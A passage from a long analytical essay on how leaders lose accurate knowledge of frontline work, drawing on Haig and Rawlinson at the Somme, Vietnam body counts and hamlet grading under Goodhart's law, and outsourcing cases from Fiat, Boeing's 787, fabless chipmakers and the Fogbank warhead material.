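On 1 July 1916 the British attacked German trenches near the river Somme and suffered about 57,000 casualties. Sir Henry Rawlinson, whose Fourth Army made the main attack, had first proposed to advance 1,000 to 2,000 yards on a front of 20,000. Haig wanted to break through and send in cavalry, so he doubled the distance to the first objective. *Haig versus Rawlinson* (2006), which draws on Robin Prior and Trevor Wilson's study of Rawlinson, *Command on the Western Front* (1992), points out that this halved the intensity of the bombardment, because the same guns had to cover twice as much ground.

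Haig's objective, like the call-centre manager's 4-minute target, depended on an assumption about how the work would go. But he could have worked out the problem at his desk from the number of guns and a map, without visiting a trench. Rawlinson saw the problem but argued his case weakly and gave way.

The news that came back also failed to change the plan. By 30 June, after nearly a week of shelling, Rawlinson had evidence that the German artillery was still in action and that many deep dugouts were intact, but he attacked the next morning anyway. He also wrongly believed that the shells had cut most of the barbed wire. *Haig versus Rawlinson* attributes that mistake to poor intelligence, whereas the historian Tim Travers thinks both Haig and Rawlinson had plenty of evidence that the wire was unbroken. If Travers is right, ignorance caused very little of what went wrong that morning.

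Once the attack began, the delays mattered more. Sir Thomas Morland, who commanded X Corps, and Oliver Nugent, who commanded its Ulster division, had both set up observation posts in treetops. Nugent's men broke into the German position, but the attacks on either side failed. According to Cyril Falls's history of the division (1922), Nugent asked soon after 8.30 whether to hold back his last brigade, which would be exposed on both flanks. The corps told him to send it on and reversed the order within the hour, but the brigade had gone by the time the new order arrived. At the southern end of the battlefield, XIII Corps took its objectives and Rawlinson kept it there, which Sheffield and others regard as a missed opportunity.

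*The True Texture of the Somme*, from the Western Front Association, points out that on 2 July nobody could yet judge the scale of the losses. Haig wrote in his diary that day that casualties were estimated at over 40,000, which he did not consider severe for the number of men engaged.

In *Command in War* (1985), the military historian Martin van Creveld argues that an organisation without enough information can either gather more or rearrange the task so that each part needs less. He thought the British did neither on the Somme and relied instead on a detailed timetable from above. GHQ's instructions even covered how many sandbags each man should carry. Units therefore had to keep to the plan while no one above them could tell whether it was working.

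### How headquarters received bad news

Faster communications would not have helped with the dugouts, because Rawlinson already knew about them. Travers, in *The Killing Ground* (1987), attributes this kind of failure to the army's habits. According to *Tim Travers's Haig*, an online summary and critique of the book, officers won promotion largely through personal favour, so calling an attack hopeless could ruin an officer's career. Rawlinson's tactical notes, issued before the Somme, warned that criticism of superiors would "rebound on the heads of the critics."

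Haig learned at Staff College in the 1890s that a commander-in-chief should choose the objectives and leave the execution to the men on the spot. Travers compares GHQ to a god who sets a clock running and then retreats to watch. What Haig learned is close to Drucker's view of delegation, but it leaves out the letters Drucker described, in which managers told their boss how he hindered them. Haig wrote in his college notes that a commander should demand unanimity and not let subordinates advance their own ideas. A supervisor who delegates on those terms can leave people alone for years and never hear that the goal is wrong.

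Haig's chief of intelligence, John Charteris, is the usual example of a subordinate who supplied good news. According to the Military Intelligence Museum's *Charteris J, Brigadier*, he was still predicting in his reports in September 1916 that the Germans would collapse before the end of the year. Haig believed him and continued the offensive. Desmond Morton, who served on Haig's staff, recalled that Haig hated new information, especially if it contradicted what he already thought.

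Charteris may well have believed his own reports. The British learned about German morale partly from prisoners and the letters they carried, though the Australian War Memorial notes that each one rarely revealed much. Someone hoping for a German collapse could find signs of one in this material, and newly captured soldiers are hardly a fair sample of an army that is still fighting. The historian Jim Beach, who has written a book on why the British thought they were winning, treats the relationship between Haig and Charteris as a continuing controversy.

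One weakness in Travers's case, which his critic stresses, is that much of his evidence about GHQ comes from men who disliked Haig, including Lloyd George and Sir Henry Wilson, a general whom Haig had passed over for promotion. Andrewwilliams.tv's *On the Staff* also disputes that GHQ was isolated. Many of its staff had fought and been wounded in the line, and they did visit the front.

Haig could also be persuaded. For the next big attack, on 14 July, Rawlinson wanted to assemble his men in no man's land at night and advance at dawn. Haig objected that the troops were not trained well enough. Rawlinson insisted, with strong support from his corps commanders, and his men overran the German front line. He had two-thirds as many guns as on 1 July but only an eighteenth as much trench to attack, or about twelve times as many guns per yard of trench. So an objection from below could improve a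 plan, at least when several generals made it together, but a lone battalion commander had much less chance of changing one.

### Why generals stayed back

Frank Davies and Graham Maddocks, in *Bloody Red Tabs* (1995), counted 78 generals of Britain and its empire who died as a result of active service. In a review, Buckham calls the research comprehensive but warns that the book sets out to prove a thesis. Generals could be in danger even at a headquarters in a château. Major-General Baldock's only battle ended when shrapnel hit him in the head at his, according to *Surnames beginning with B*, part of a biographical list of generals from the University of Birmingham.

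These deaths refute the idea that generals as a class kept themselves safe, but they don't show that generals knew enough about the front. Many of the dead had commanded brigades or divisions, and so had little say over where and when the army would attack. Being close to the front could also leave a commander knowing less. In July 1916 shells and gas drove Brigadier-General Reginald Kentish out of his headquarters near the front line, killed his signal officer and cut all his communications. A general in a forward trench could see a few hundred yards ahead, but he might be unable to find out what was happening elsewhere or send for help.

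The higher a commander's rank, the less his work had to do with what he could see from a trench. Defence-in-Depth's *The Battle of the Somme and German Battle Management* (2016) describes how German commanders spent the battle moving men and supplies. Ninety-six divisions fought there, lasting about two weeks on average before they needed relief, and each needed 100 tonnes of wood, cement, wire and similar material a day. A commander deciding which division to withdraw was better off where the railways and telephone lines met than at the front. But he needed honest reports to know how exhausted each division was.

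The British learned to make better use of a position behind the line. For the attack on Messines in June 1917, Second Army put a report centre in a château about four miles from the front because the building already had a large telephone exchange. Aircraft dropped messages nearby, and a wireless section intercepted others. Staff decided whom each report affected and passed it on. They handled 542 messages between dawn and midnight on the first day. The army's director of signals told the other armies to set up something similar.

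Generals lost touch with the front unevenly. Aimée Fox's *Learning to Fight* (2018) describes an army that wrote down good methods but left individuals free to accept or ignore them. Communications still improved, and Hall's *Communications and British Operations on the Western Front, 1914-1918* dates a flexible system to 1918. Sheffield and other revisionist historians also think the army learned from its costly early battles. But at Epéhy in September 1918, the telephone, telegraph and wireless all failed, and divisional headquarters again had to wait hours to learn what had happened.

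Paddy Griffith defended the British army and thought highly of its tactics, but he considered it fair to criticise its commanders as aloof. He also thought Haig's choice of ground for the 1917 offensive was unwise.

### Experience of another war

Most of these generals had once done the work themselves, unlike Bainbridge's later operators. The Western Front Association's *British Divisional Commanders During the Great War* gives the example of C.G. Blackader, who had served in West Africa and helped defend Ladysmith in the Boer War. Rawlinson had led a mounted column in South Africa that marched 5,211 miles in about 13 months and lost 12 men killed, an experience very unlike the Somme.

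The generals' knowledge was therefore out of date rather than absent. Haig's notes from Staff College describe a battle in three stages, with cavalry ready to complete the victory. In 1927 he still thought that only the Aisne, in September 1914, had been "a normal battle". This view of battle helps explain his hopes for the cavalry in 1916. He and his colleagues had also risen very quickly. The five men who commanded armies in mid-1916 had commanded only divisions in 1914, so they had no experience of attacks on this scale.

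Recent experience of the fighting was not enough for a general to set good goals either. Drawing on the fighting at Neuve Chapelle, Rawlinson wrote that the army should "bite and hold", which meant taking a small piece of the German line and letting the enemy lose men trying to get it back. Sixteen months later he abandoned this approach under pressure from Haig.

### Lossberg's authority

The Germans sometimes dealt with the gap between headquarters and the front by sending an officer who could inspect the front and give orders there. When the French attacked in Champagne in September 1915, the German Third Army asked permission to pull back. According to HistoryNet, the high command replaced the army's chief of staff with Fritz von Lossberg, a newly promoted colonel. Lossberg asked his new commander for *Vollmacht*, roughly a power of attorney, and got it. He left only small outposts on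 the crest facing the French, in keeping with his belief that a defence should be hidden from the enemy, then drove to each corps headquarters and ordered the same arrangement there. On the Somme, according to Peebles Profiles' *Fritz von Loßberg*, the army commander again let him go to the front with full power to issue orders.

Van Creveld calls someone a commander sends to look on his behalf a "directed telescope". Lossberg filled this role, but he could also act on what he saw. He didn't have to send a report up through several levels and wait for an order, so his instructions suited the ground as he had just found it. He also had less reason to soften bad news, because his superiors had sent him to put things right.

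The comparison is somewhat unfair to the British. Lossberg was defending, so he could inspect his own positions and use the telephone lines behind them, while British commanders needed news from men who had crossed into enemy trenches. He was also deciding how to hold a line after others had decided that the army should hold it.

But German higher commanders also worked well behind the line, so distance alone can't explain why the British fared worse. The speed and accuracy of the news commanders received probably mattered more, and so did the treatment of officers who brought them bad news. By 1918 the British had done a good deal to make the news faster and more accurate, but better telephones couldn't change how those officers were treated.

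## What happens when a war is steered by reported numbers?

British commanders on the Somme often waited hours for news. In Vietnam half a century later, American commanders had radios, helicopters and mainframe computers, and received more reports than they could use. But the war had no front line to follow on a map, and guerrillas might control a village by night and leave it at dawn, so officials judged progress largely by statistics.

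### The McNamara fallacy

Robert McNamara, the US secretary of defense from 1961 to 1968, had built his reputation by analysing statistics for the army's air forces in the Second World War, and the military's reliance on statistics in Vietnam became associated with him. *The War in Numbers* (2024), a chapter in a history of the Vietnam War, argues that the military would probably have relied on statistics almost as much without him, since its briefings were still full of them long after he left.

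Daniel Yankelovich, a marketing researcher, described the McNamara fallacy in four steps. People first measure whatever is easy to measure, which he thought was fine as far as it went. They then disregard what is hard to measure, or give it an arbitrary number. Next they presume that what is hard to measure isn't important, which he called blindness. Finally they say it doesn't exist, which he called suicide.

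Writers usually date this passage to 1972 and cite Yankelovich's "Corporate Priorities", as Stavrow does in *The McNamara Fallacy*. Yankelovich seems to have used it earlier, in a speech to the Sales Executives Club of New York on 15 October 1971. *Role Conflict* (Nason and Armstrong, 1972) mentions a speech he gave to the club, and Zornow's talk there, *The Meaning of Marketing* (1971), has the same date. Yankelovich was warning marketers about their own methods, and he praised McNamara's approach before naming its weakness.

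A story in Rufus Phillips's *Why Vietnam Matters* (2008) illustrates the fallacy. In 1962 Edward Lansdale, an air force general, told McNamara that his list of measures lacked an "x-factor". McNamara pencilled it in and asked what it was. Lansdale said it was the feelings of ordinary rural Vietnamese, and McNamara rubbed it out.

### Attrition and the body count

The United States ruled out a large ground invasion of North Vietnam, so General William Westmoreland, who took command in 1964, relied on attrition. He hoped to reach a "crossover point", after which the enemy would lose soldiers faster than it could replace them and its leaders would eventually give up. Dave Palmer, a critic quoted in *Crossover Points*, compared this to killing a tree by plucking its leaves faster than new ones could sprout.

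To estimate enemy losses, soldiers counted the bodies after a fight and reported the total. Headquarters then added 28 for every 100 reported dead, and later 35, to allow for wounded men who would die or never fight again. At the later rate, a report of 200 bodies became 270 losses, whether or not the count was accurate.

Officers had good reason to report high body counts, because a low count could keep them from being promoted. Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded a battalion in Vietnam and later led US forces in the 1991 war against Iraq, recalled that when he said he didn't know his body count, the caller would tell him to make one up, and eventually he would say 250. According to *Douglas Kinnard, Army brigadier general and professor, dies at 91* (2013), Kinnard once overheard a colonel tell a general that the Viet Cong, the communist guerrillas in the South, were getting harder to find.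 The general replied, "Well, brigade commanders aren't." According to *Vietnam War body count controversy*, junior officers said in a 1970 army study that superiors had given them quotas and sent them back to recount until they had enough.

Officers also had little time to show any other kind of success. Askonas (2017), in *A Vicious Entanglement, Part V*, notes that they usually held a field command for only six or twelve months. Winning a district's support for the government took longer, but an aggressive officer could raise his body count within weeks.

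Some units checked body counts more strictly. A tank veteran writes in *Myth body counts were falsified* that a senior officer had to verify every report, and that his crew sometimes hauled the dead out on their tanks for verification. Such a check would stop officers from inventing bodies, but they could still count dead civilians as soldiers.

### Grading hamlets

In January 1967 the Americans began to measure something closer to what Lansdale had wanted on the list. Under the Hamlet Evaluation System, which McNamara had requested, the American adviser in each district graded every hamlet each month on security, government services and economic life. An A meant the government had almost eliminated the Viet Cong and was serving the people well, B and C meant reasonably secure government control, D and E meant increasing Viet Cong influence, and VC meant enemy control. Computers in Saigon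 compiled the grades.

The share of hamlets graded A, B or C rose from 40% in January 1967 to 81% in early 1970, but fewer than 4% had an A. Under a policy called "fast-and-thin", officials preferred superficial control of many hamlets to firmer control of a few, and the 81% figure didn't show how firm the control was.

The army hired a company to test the system. For *Hamlet Evaluation System Study* (Pool, Fowler and colleagues, 1968), Vietnamese interviewers questioned 543 residents and 66 local officials in 106 hamlets. The researchers graded each hamlet from the answers and calculated how closely their grades correlated with the advisers' grades, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. For grades based on hamlet chiefs' answers, the correlation was 0.53 for security and 0.30 for development. For grades based on villagers' answers, it was only 0.07 overall. The villager-based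 grades were within one letter of the advisers' grades in 69% of hamlets, but chance alone would have produced 67%.

Pool and colleagues nevertheless called the system "basically sound", because many of the advisers' grades came within one letter of the grades based on interviews. They also found the security grades more reliable than the development grades. They noted that the villagers could speak to only 16 of the system's 35 topics, and that an adviser who disagreed with the villagers might be right. But the advisers' agreement with the chiefs is weaker support than it looks, because some advisers may have been repeating what the chiefs had told them. Of the 40 advisers interviewed, 30 used district chiefs as a source and 18 used village or hamlet chiefs. The interviewers also could not safely enter hamlets graded E or VC, which had made up two-fifths of the total that January.

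The study has some evidence that closeness to the work helped. Ten of the 18 advisers who spoke Vietnamese were more aware than average of local non-military problems, compared with seven of the 22 who didn't. Advisers with many hamlets found it hard to get that close. Only one of the six who had to grade 80 or more hamlets had visited at least four-fifths of them.

Researchers disagree about how much career concerns influenced the grades. *The War in Numbers* holds that officers often raised grades to look successful. Pool and colleagues found no sign of deliberate inflation, though the advisers were more optimistic than other sources about development. Both consider the grades useful, and *The War in Numbers* judges them more realistic than the body count. *The Dynamics of Violence in Vietnam* later used them as data on which side controlled which territory.

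### What the generals believed

In 1974 Kinnard, who served two tours in Vietnam and became a political scientist, sent 60 questions to 173 army generals who had commanded there between 1965 and 1972, and promised them anonymity. Jones, of the US Army War College, reports in a review of Kinnard's book *The War Managers* (1977) that 64% completed the questionnaire. Body counts were "often inflated" according to 61%, and 55% called the kill ratio, which compares enemy deaths with one's own, a misleading way to estimate progress. One general quoted in History News Network's *In Praise of Douglas Kinnard* said that many commanders sent false reports to avoid losing their commands.

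The generals who answered did so after American troops had left, when it was easier to criticise the war, and more than a third did not answer. A general could also say that counts were often inflated without admitting that his own were. But some generals had doubts at the time. HistoryNet quotes Frederick Weyand, who commanded the 25th Infantry Division, as saying that he didn't know his division's body count and didn't much care.

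If most of the others also had doubts during the war, the false reports had not fooled them. Their experience as soldiers let them recognise an implausible count, but many of them apparently kept passing such counts to their superiors.

### How a measure parts from its aim

A proxy measure usually tracks the aim well enough until people are rewarded for raising it. They then look for the easiest way to raise it, which may do nothing for the aim. This is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in 1975. Askonas applies the law's usual wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," to the body count.

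People can raise a reported number by falsifying it or by shifting their effort to whatever increases it. Inspectors can catch false reports, but shifted effort is harder to detect because the number is accurate. *The War in Numbers* gives an example from 1964, when American advisers began to judge South Vietnam's coastal patrols by how many fishing boats they searched for weapons. The patrols moved from places where they were more likely to find smugglers to crowded fishing grounds, where they could search many boats quickly.

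Suppose that a patrol boat spends 30 days a month at sea. On a quiet stretch of coast it can search 5 boats a day, and one in 50 carries arms. Among the fishing fleet it can search 40 a day, but only one in 2,000 does. These figures are invented, but they show how the search count can rise while the patrol does less and less of what it is for:

| Days on the quiet coast | Days among the fishing fleet | Boats searched | Arms shipments found, on average |
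|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 500 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 20 | 850 | 1.4 |
| 0 | 30 | 1,200 | 0.6 |

An officer who had patrolled that coast would guess at once where the extra 700 searches came from. A supervisor who knew only the search count would think the patrols had more than doubled their effort. Seeing the last column would help, but he might still misread it. Fewer finds could mean that the searches had scared the smugglers off, and he would need to know where the boats had been to rule that out.

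Some officials thought they could correct for exaggeration. *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 6 b*, from the Defense Department's secret history of the war, includes the argument that enemy losses were overstated but that the bias was "reasonably consistent", so the trend was still informative. That would be right if the bias were constant. If commanders always report double the true figure, a reported rise from 1,000 to 1,200 means enemy losses grew by a fifth. But if their superiors press them harder and they start to multiply by 2.4, they will report the same rise even if the true figure has stayed at 500.

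People with no experience of the field could sometimes spot the problem by comparing two reported numbers. In Operation Speedy Express, the 9th Infantry Division under Julian Ewell reported 10,899 enemy dead but only 748 captured weapons. Anyone in Washington could have calculated that this was about 15 bodies for each weapon. Shells and bombs kill people whose weapons nobody recovers, so the ratio does not prove that most of the dead were civilians, but it was a good reason to ask whether they were. Officials responsible for winning over the countryside were furious at Ewell's methods, but Westmoreland's successor, Creighton Abrams, promoted him.

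### Too many measures

Relying mainly on Gregory Daddis's *No Sure Victory* (2011), Askonas writes that the American command collected more than 180 measures and that Westmoreland knew the body count was limited. He rejects the familiar story that headquarters steered by the body count, and argues instead that the command lacked a strategy for deciding which measures mattered. If the body count rose while hamlet grades fell, for instance, an officer could not tell whether the war was going well without a theory of how killing enemy soldiers would help the government win over villages.

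Daddis's finding doesn't fit the McNamara fallacy well, because an army that grades hamlets on their schools and clinics isn't assuming that only deaths matter. It fits Yankelovich's remark about arbitrary numbers better, because each hamlet's letter grade combined its clinic, school and militia. Hayek similarly complained that statistics lump together unlike things.

The total body count may not have been far wrong, in which case better counting would not have rescued the strategy. Askonas puts the error at no more than 15 or 20%, because shelling and bombing caused many of the deaths, and he thinks those were assessed more carefully. *The War in Numbers* also considers the total plausible, but argues that troops could seldom inspect bombed areas, so many deaths went uncounted and roughly balanced the invented ones.

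Alain Enthoven and K. Wayne Smith, who had worked in the Pentagon's systems analysis office, went further in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971), arguing that the war had suffered from too little analysis. They were defending their own profession, but an episode from October 1963 supports them. The State Department's intelligence bureau used the kind of statistics McNamara trusted to show that the war was going badly. He could have used the analysis to correct his view, but he was furious and asked the secretary of state to make sure it never happened again.

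Others blame the goal. *The Intelligence Community's Struggle to Paint a Clear Picture in Vietnam* summarises Andrew Krepinevich's argument that the army applied attrition to a war that called for counterinsurgency, which means protecting and winning over the population. In Kinnard's survey, 58% of the generals said that "search and destroy", the tactic of hunting enemy units, was unsound or had become so, and 68% thought that the war's objectives were not as clear as they might have been. Askonas partly defends Westmoreland, because he faced large regular units as well as guerrillas and could not protect villages while those units were free to attack them.

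### Ignorance or unwillingness

McNamara's case does not fit well with the idea that ignorance explained the failure. If it did, better information should have changed the decisions. By December 1963 he was admitting that the war was going badly. In a 1965 memorandum, reprinted as *Robert S. McNamara's Advice to President Johnson in 1965*, he wrote that the Viet Cong "are winning now" and recommended sending many more troops.

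Two years later he had changed his advice. Westmoreland believed he had reached the crossover point in March 1967, and the military wanted another 200,000 men. The *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* (1967), which his aide John McNaughton prepared and marked as a rough draft, reported Westmoreland's claim but argued against the request. It set out an alternative of at most 30,000 more men. It also described widespread corruption, an apathetic population and "rot in the fabric", none of which a body count measures, and argued that the enemy controlled the pace of the fighting and could match any American increase. An enemy who can avoid battle can keep its losses below its replacements, so more American troops might never bring about the crossover.

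*Pentagon Papers Part IV C 7 b* credits McNamara with leading the attempt that year to reduce the bombing of North Vietnam, with quantitative support from McNaughton. In a message to Johnson about the options, McNamara passed on the CIA's view that none of them would weaken Hanoi's determination. The favourable numbers had not persuaded McNamara, after whom the fallacy is named, partly because he had other numbers to consider.

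Unwillingness to correct the figures is easier to document at Westmoreland's headquarters. By early 1967 his intelligence staff knew that they had badly undercounted the guerrillas, the militia and the Viet Cong's political organisation. Their figure for the political organisation, 39,175, had not changed since January 1966. Their chief, Joseph McChristian, had better figures ready by May, but Westmoreland blocked them because he worried about how the press, Congress and the president would react. McChristian's successor, Phillip Davidson, told his officers that headquarters would not accept a total higher than the one the press already had. In October headquarters dropped the militia and the political organisation from the total, which fell from 295,840 to 235,852.

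Davidson said he was convinced that the enemy was getting weaker, so he may have thought he was correcting a mistake. But an officer who decides in advance which way a figure must move can't learn from it. At the end of January 1968, when the communists launched the Tet Offensive, a wave of attacks across South Vietnam, headquarters listed 55,744 North Vietnamese regulars in the South. By July it had raised its January figure to 93,501. *The War in Numbers* suggests that with honest figures, officials might have taken warnings of an offensive more seriously.

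Unwillingness therefore explains the generals' conduct in Saigon better than ignorance does, but it left people above them ignorant. Headquarters raised its January figure to 77,800 within a month of the attack and apparently did not tell even the White House. Johnson had probably also never understood that the daily figure he saw for American dead was often well below the true one, because it left out deaths whose reports had not yet arrived. He could not discount errors he did not know about, whereas a battalion commander could discount a body count he had invented himself.

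Commanders also lacked knowledge that experience of the fighting would not have given them. Askonas thinks Westmoreland's worst error was to underestimate the losses that North Vietnam would accept. A general could have spent a year on patrol and learned exactly how his men produced their body counts, but he would still have had to guess how many losses the leaders in Hanoi would tolerate.

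## Can an organisation that stops making things still specify them?

The American headquarters in Saigon had thousands of people under it who knew how body counts were produced. By contrast, a company that buys its parts from suppliers, or a government that closed a factory twenty years ago, may employ nobody who knows how to make what it wants. It still has to write a specification, which states what the product must do or consist of, exactly enough for someone else to make it. Manufacturers use specifications to set goals for their suppliers, so industry offers a test of premises 2 and 4 on whole organisations.

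### Buying capacity and buying knowledge

In *Is the Make-Buy Decision Process a Core Competence?* (1996), Charles Fine and Daniel Whitney of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology distinguished two reasons for using a supplier. A company that depends on a supplier for capacity knows how to make the part but lacks the machines, money or time to make enough of it. A company that depends on a supplier for knowledge doesn't know how to make the part. The two companies may place identical orders, but the first can tell when a price is too high or a delivery date is unrealistic, and can take the work back if it has to. The second more or less has to believe what the supplier tells it, so its control is close to nominal.

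Fine and Whitney also asked how separable the part is from the rest of the product. Depending on a supplier for knowledge is most dangerous when the part interacts closely with everything around it, because the buyer has to understand the part to design the rest. The skills they thought a company should keep included writing a competent specification and checking that the supplier had met it.

Suppose a carmaker buys the five panels that surround a door and lets each be up to 0.5 mm out. The errors can add up to 2.5 mm, but the door shuts properly only if they total no more than 1 mm, so it may not shut properly even if every supplier meets its specification. The carmaker could demand 0.2 mm from all five, or it could allow 0.35 mm on the two panels that are hardest to make accurately and demand 0.1 mm on the three easiest. Either way, the errors total at most 1 mm. The carmaker can find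 the fault by adding up the tolerances, but it needs some knowledge of how suppliers press panels to choose the cheaper remedy.

### Engine makers and a carmaker

The big aircraft-engine makers kept their knowledge of parts they bought. *Knowledge Specialization, Organizational Coupling, and the Boundaries of the Firm* (Stefano Brusoni, Andrea Prencipe and Keith Pavitt, 2001) looks at engine control systems, which regulate fuel flow, among other things. Digital electronics had begun to replace the older hydraulic and mechanical systems. The engine makers bought much of the new equipment from specialists, but they still employed people who understood it and did their own research on it.

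Brusoni and colleagues give two reasons for this apparent waste. The technologies in an engine advance at different speeds, so progress in one can leave another unable to keep up, and engineers can't fully predict how a change in one part will affect the others. A digital controller could also do things that a mechanical one couldn't, and someone had to decide which of these an engine needed. An engine maker that knew only how to order the old kind of controller would have had trouble deciding.

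The evidence covers a few firms, all successful, in an industry where regulators hold the engine maker responsible for the whole engine. It shows that a firm can stop making a part and still specify it well, but it is weaker evidence about firms that do not keep their knowledge of the part.

Fiat is the better-known example of that. During the 1990s it handed suppliers much of the design and engineering of its components. Markus Becker and Francesco Zirpoli called the result "hollowing-out" in a 2003 study of the company and developed the argument in *The limits of design and engineering outsourcing* (2011). The trouble appeared in qualities of the whole car, such as quietness, handling and crash protection, which no single component provides. Engineers have to trade these qualities off against each other, which requires a sense of what each component could be made to do. Fiat's engineers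 had stopped designing components and mainly specified and coordinated them. By Zirpoli and Becker's account, they gradually lost the knowledge of components that the trade-offs depended on, and dividing the car into modules had not removed the need for it. Fiat later took part of the work back.

This is about as close as the manufacturing literature comes to premise 4. People who kept only the job of specifying became worse at it. But Fiat was still assembling cars throughout, so running a factory had not preserved the knowledge. Its engineers had given up design, with all the small decisions that go into it. Fiat is also only one company, and its other troubles in those years could have made its cars worse.

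### The Boeing 787

Boeing launched the 787 airliner in 2004 and planned to deliver the first one in May 2008. According to Christopher Tang and Joshua Zimmerman's 2009 study of the programme, suppliers were to do about 70% of the development and production, compared with 35 to 50% for the older 737. The kind of work they did also changed, which mattered as much as the increase in amount. Boeing had usually done the detailed design itself and given suppliers drawings to follow. On the 787, the main suppliers designed their own sections, paid much of the development cost and managed suppliers of their own. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries in Japan made the wings, which Boeing had always made itself. Boeing expected to join the finished sections at its factory near Seattle in about three days.

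One of Boeing's own engineers, John Hart-Smith, had warned against this sort of plan in *Out-sourced Profits*, a paper he gave at an internal company symposium in February 2001. He argued that outsourcing a job doesn't make its cost disappear. The company at the top, he wrote, has to send people to help its suppliers with quality and technical problems, or its performance can never exceed that of its least capable supplier. He also recalled that subcontractors had made money on the DC-10 airliner while its builder, Douglas, which later became part of Boeing through a merger, carried the losses.

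The first 787 sections arrived incomplete, and Boeing's workers in Seattle had to finish work that suppliers should have done elsewhere. The plane first flew in December 2009, more than two years behind schedule, and the first customer received one in September 2011, 40 months late. Boeing also bought some of the work back. In 2009 it paid about $1 billion, counting advances that it wrote off, for the South Carolina factory where Vought made the rear fuselage, and it acquired the neighbouring plant that joined fuselage sections together. Jim Albaugh, who by then ran Boeing's airliner business, said in 2011 that the company had given work to firms that had never done it before and then not supervised them closely enough. He thought it had spent far more on recovering than it would have spent keeping the key technologies closer to home.

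Albaugh's account of the 787 suggests that Boeing still knew how to design a fuselage but had organised the project in a way that left this knowledge unused, although writers often cite the programme as proof that a company that stops making things forgets how. Boeing rescued the programme by sending its own engineers to its suppliers. If it had depended on those suppliers for knowledge throughout, as Fine and Whitney feared, it would have had no engineers able to help.

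Other causes contributed. Nobody had built such a large airliner mostly from carbon fibre before, fasteners ran short, and a strike stopped Boeing's own factories for about eight weeks in 2008. Putting parts together is also hard for a company that makes them itself. The Airbus A380 arrived nearly two years late, mainly because Airbus's own sites in Germany and France had used different versions of their design software and the wiring didn't fit.

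In December 2025, Boeing bought back more of its manufacturing by completing its purchase of Spirit AeroSystems, which was part of Boeing until 2005. Spirit makes fuselages for the 737 and the front section of the 787. Boeing agreed to the purchase a few months after a panel blew off a 737 in flight in January 2024. Investigators found that the bolts meant to hold the panel were missing, and that workers had opened it at Boeing's factory to correct Spirit's faulty rivets. Both firms therefore contributed to the accident, and common ownership may make such problems easier to discuss without eliminating them.

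### Designers without factories

Chip design is the strongest evidence against the worry that organisations lose the ability to specify what they no longer make. Nvidia and Qualcomm specify every wire in some of the most complicated objects anyone makes, yet have never owned a factory that could make them. AMD gave up its factories in 2009 and later became a much stronger competitor. Intel kept its own and fell behind the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, so owning a factory doesn't guarantee that a company knows how to make the best chips.

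The arrangement works because the manufacturer writes down much of what designers need to know. It issues rules, such as how close together two wires can run, and models of how each component will behave. Software checks the design against the rules before manufacturing starts. Designers therefore get a precise statement of the process's limits, and a new one each time the process changes. Few fuselage suppliers could write such rules. The largest chip designers also employ engineers who know manufacturing and who work with the manufacturer for years before a new process is ready, much as the aircraft-engine makers kept people who understood controllers.

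Rahul Kapoor and Ron Adner's *What Firms Make vs. What They Know* (2012) tries to separate statistically the effect of making an input from the effect of knowing about it. It compares how soon makers of memory chips brought each new generation to market from 1974 to 2005. Some firms made certain inputs themselves and others bought them, and some of the buyers had built up their own knowledge of what they were buying. That knowledge helped buyers keep up. How much it helped, and how much making the input helped, depended on whether the new generation changed a single component or the way components worked together.

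The result counts against a strict reading of premise 2, because a firm can understand a component through research without producing it. It doesn't show that a firm can do without that understanding. The firms may also have differed in other ways, since a company that studies what it buys is probably well run. All of them made memory chips, so none had given up manufacturing as completely as Nvidia.

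The cases suggest that three things help a company keep its ability to specify the parts it buys in. The first is a stable interface between the part and the rest of the product, which lets the buyer reuse what it already knows about how they fit. A standard bolt is the extreme case. The second is keeping engineers who can judge a supplier's proposal, and giving them enough real work that good ones stay. The third is technology that changes slowly, because a specification then remains accurate for longer.

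But when a subject changes slowly, managers find it hard to justify keeping engineers who specialise in it. The arrangement then depends on the supplier, and it fails if the supplier stops keeping such engineers too.

### A material that came out too pure

In 2000 the United States decided to refurbish the W76, a nuclear warhead that its submarines carry, and needed a fresh supply of a material code-named Fogbank. Its composition is secret, but *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, in The War Zone, reports that experts think it is an aerogel, an extremely light solid with gas where a gel would have liquid. Because a senior official once called it an "interstage material", they have also concluded that it sits between the two stages of a hydrogen bomb. The Y-12 weapons plant in Tennessee had made Fogbank in the 1980s, then closed the production line and dismantled it.

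The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the American weapons plants, recognised the danger from the start and listed Fogbank among the programme's highest risks. According to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, the agency had kept few records of how Fogbank was made, and almost all the staff who knew the process had retired or left. The NNSA sensibly planned to build a new plant early enough to leave two years for relearning the process, practise in the meantime in a small surviving pilot plant, and consider an easier substitute.

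The NNSA carried out hardly any of this as planned. The new plant was due in March 2005 but started about a year late, which halved the time for relearning. It was the first new manufacturing facility at Y-12 in 30 years, and the contractor underestimated how long it would take to train staff and calibrate instruments. The pilot plant ran from 2000 to 2003, when the agency moved the money to other weapons, and resumed for a while in 2004. The agency dropped the substitute almost immediately, partly because the Navy preferred a material that had been through nuclear tests and partly because the agency was confident that it could make Fogbank again, having made it before. An internal review of an earlier warhead had warned that this assumption is often wrong.

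In March 2007 the final batches turned out to have problems. The NNSA declared a "Code Blue", which gave Fogbank priority across its laboratories and plants, but it still missed the September deadline for the first refurbished warhead.

Los Alamos National Laboratory explained the failure in its *Nuclear Weapons Journal* in 2009. Engineers had reconstructed the old process from historical records, and the new plant that followed it made a purer material than the old plant had. But Fogbank needed a certain impurity to work as intended. The original purification process happened to leave enough of it behind, and the modern version removed it. The original makers didn't know the impurity mattered, so they never recorded, tested or controlled it. They had run into similar production failures themselves. The new engineers then added the impurity in a separate step and monitored the amount. They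 recertified the process in 2008, and the first refurbished warhead followed that September.

GAO put the extra cost at $69 million: $22 million to solve the production problems, $23 million to develop a substitute after all, and $24 million to keep an assembly plant in Texas ready. That was about 2% of the $3.1 billion the NNSA then expected the W76 programme to cost. The $69 million excludes the new plant, which the agency would have had to build anyway. The recovery took eight years from the decision to restart, although the agency spent much of that time on construction and waiting for money.

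### What had the agency lost?

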